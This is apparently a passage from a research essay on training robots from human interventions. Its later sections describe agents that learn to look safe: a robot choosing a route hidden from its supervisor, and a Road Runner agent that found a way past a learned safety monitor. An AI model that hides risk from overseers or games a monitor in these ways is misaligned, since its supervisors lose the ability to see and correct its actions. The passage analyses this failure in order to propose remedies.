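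The groups did not differ significantly in either test, and the results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the first group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The study also cannot show how much the demonstrations helped, since all three groups saw them, and no participant had to decide whether to stop the robot.

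Training for supervisors should also cover when the agent learns. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found that people judge whether a robot is learning from its visible behavior. In three of the studies, people adapted their teaching in response to a robot's scripted movements and gaze, even though the robot was not learning from them. Likewise, a supervisor who stops a robot in the morning may expect it to behave differently that afternoon, even though it updates its policy only overnight.

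### Asking what the supervisor expected

The most direct way to learn a supervisor's forecast is to ask for it right after the stop. The closest published example is the study of simulated tunnel exploration by Jiang and colleagues, who asked participants after each recording why they had intervened and whether the intervention was early, late or on time. Most answers described what the participant had seen, such as the robot being stuck near a wall. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time, which at least implies a forecast. But the researchers did not require participants to say what they thought the robot would do next, or how likely it was.

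Their procedure did avoid hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it. The simulation ended as soon as the participant intervened, so the answers could not depend on how things turned out. By contrast, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian and then sees them stay on the sidewalk may remember having been less worried than they were. Even without knowing the outcome, a supervisor may exaggerate the danger to justify the stop. A learner should at least ask supervisors what they expected before showing them any replay.

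Questions also take time, as Saunders and colleagues noted when they suggested that people explain why they block an action. In their Pong experiment, a ten-second question after each of the 120 blocks would have added 20 minutes to about four hours of supervision. But a learner also needs to know what the supervisor expected when not intervening. Asking about each of the nearly 20,000 approved actions would have taken another 55 hours, but asking about a random 1% would have taken about half an hour.

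### Agents that learn to look safe

If an agent loses reward whenever someone stops it, it can avoid the loss by behaving better or by making the supervisor expect better behavior. RLIF penalizes the agent in this way, and Cai and colleagues list other methods that train agents to need fewer interventions. Suppose a robot can carry its plate past the vase in full view of the supervisor, or take a route behind a cabinet where the supervisor cannot see how close it gets. The supervisor again gains 2 points from a safe pass and loses 10 from a breakage, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

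| Route | Actual chance of a breakage | Supervisor's forecast | Probability of a stop | Average value if nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full view | 2% | 30% | 69% | +1.8 |
| Behind the cabinet | 20% | 2% | 29% | −0.4 |

Training the robot to avoid stops would teach it to go behind the cabinet. The robot could learn this without intending to deceive, because the penalty depends only on the supervisor's forecast.

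Something similar happened in Road Runner. The agent could replay part of the first level and score more points by dying at the right moment. The network that had replaced the human supervisor blocked the usual way to do this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen and waited in the corner for the Coyote. The network did not classify this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without supervision. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training data, and the retrained version reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

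The agent had fooled a network rather than a person, but developers are giving networks more of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, with a person as a backup. Robots could also mislead people through their movements. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) showed that the mathematics of legible motion extends to deception.

One remedy is to no longer reward the agent when the supervisor doesn't stop it. Instead, a learner using the forecast reading estimates what the supervisor wants and scores the agent on what actually happens. If the learner accounts for the supervisor being unable to see behind the cabinet, it will not treat their silence as approval of the risk. How well this works depends on how accurately the learner models what the supervisor expected.

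Another way is to let people judge simulated outcomes. In *RLHS* (2025), people rate an AI consultant's advice after seeing its simulated consequences, instead of immediately. In simulations and in experiments with people, this made the advice more useful while keeping users satisfied. Similarly, after a stop, the learner could record the supervisor's original forecast, then show the supervisor a simulated continuation and ask whether they would still have stopped the agent. The simulation has to include the harm, though, and according to *RLHS*, a simple one may miss consequences that unfold over many stages.

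A robot that displays 30 planned actions but carries out only ten could learn to make the other 20 look safe. Developers should check for this by comparing the displayed plans with what the robot does when nobody intervenes. They should also track harm separately from stops, because a robot's stops could fall from 25 to 5 per 100 passes while its vase breakages rise from 2 to 10. Someone has to inspect the vase to count the breakages, because an agent that can hide a risk from its supervisor may also be able to hide the damage.
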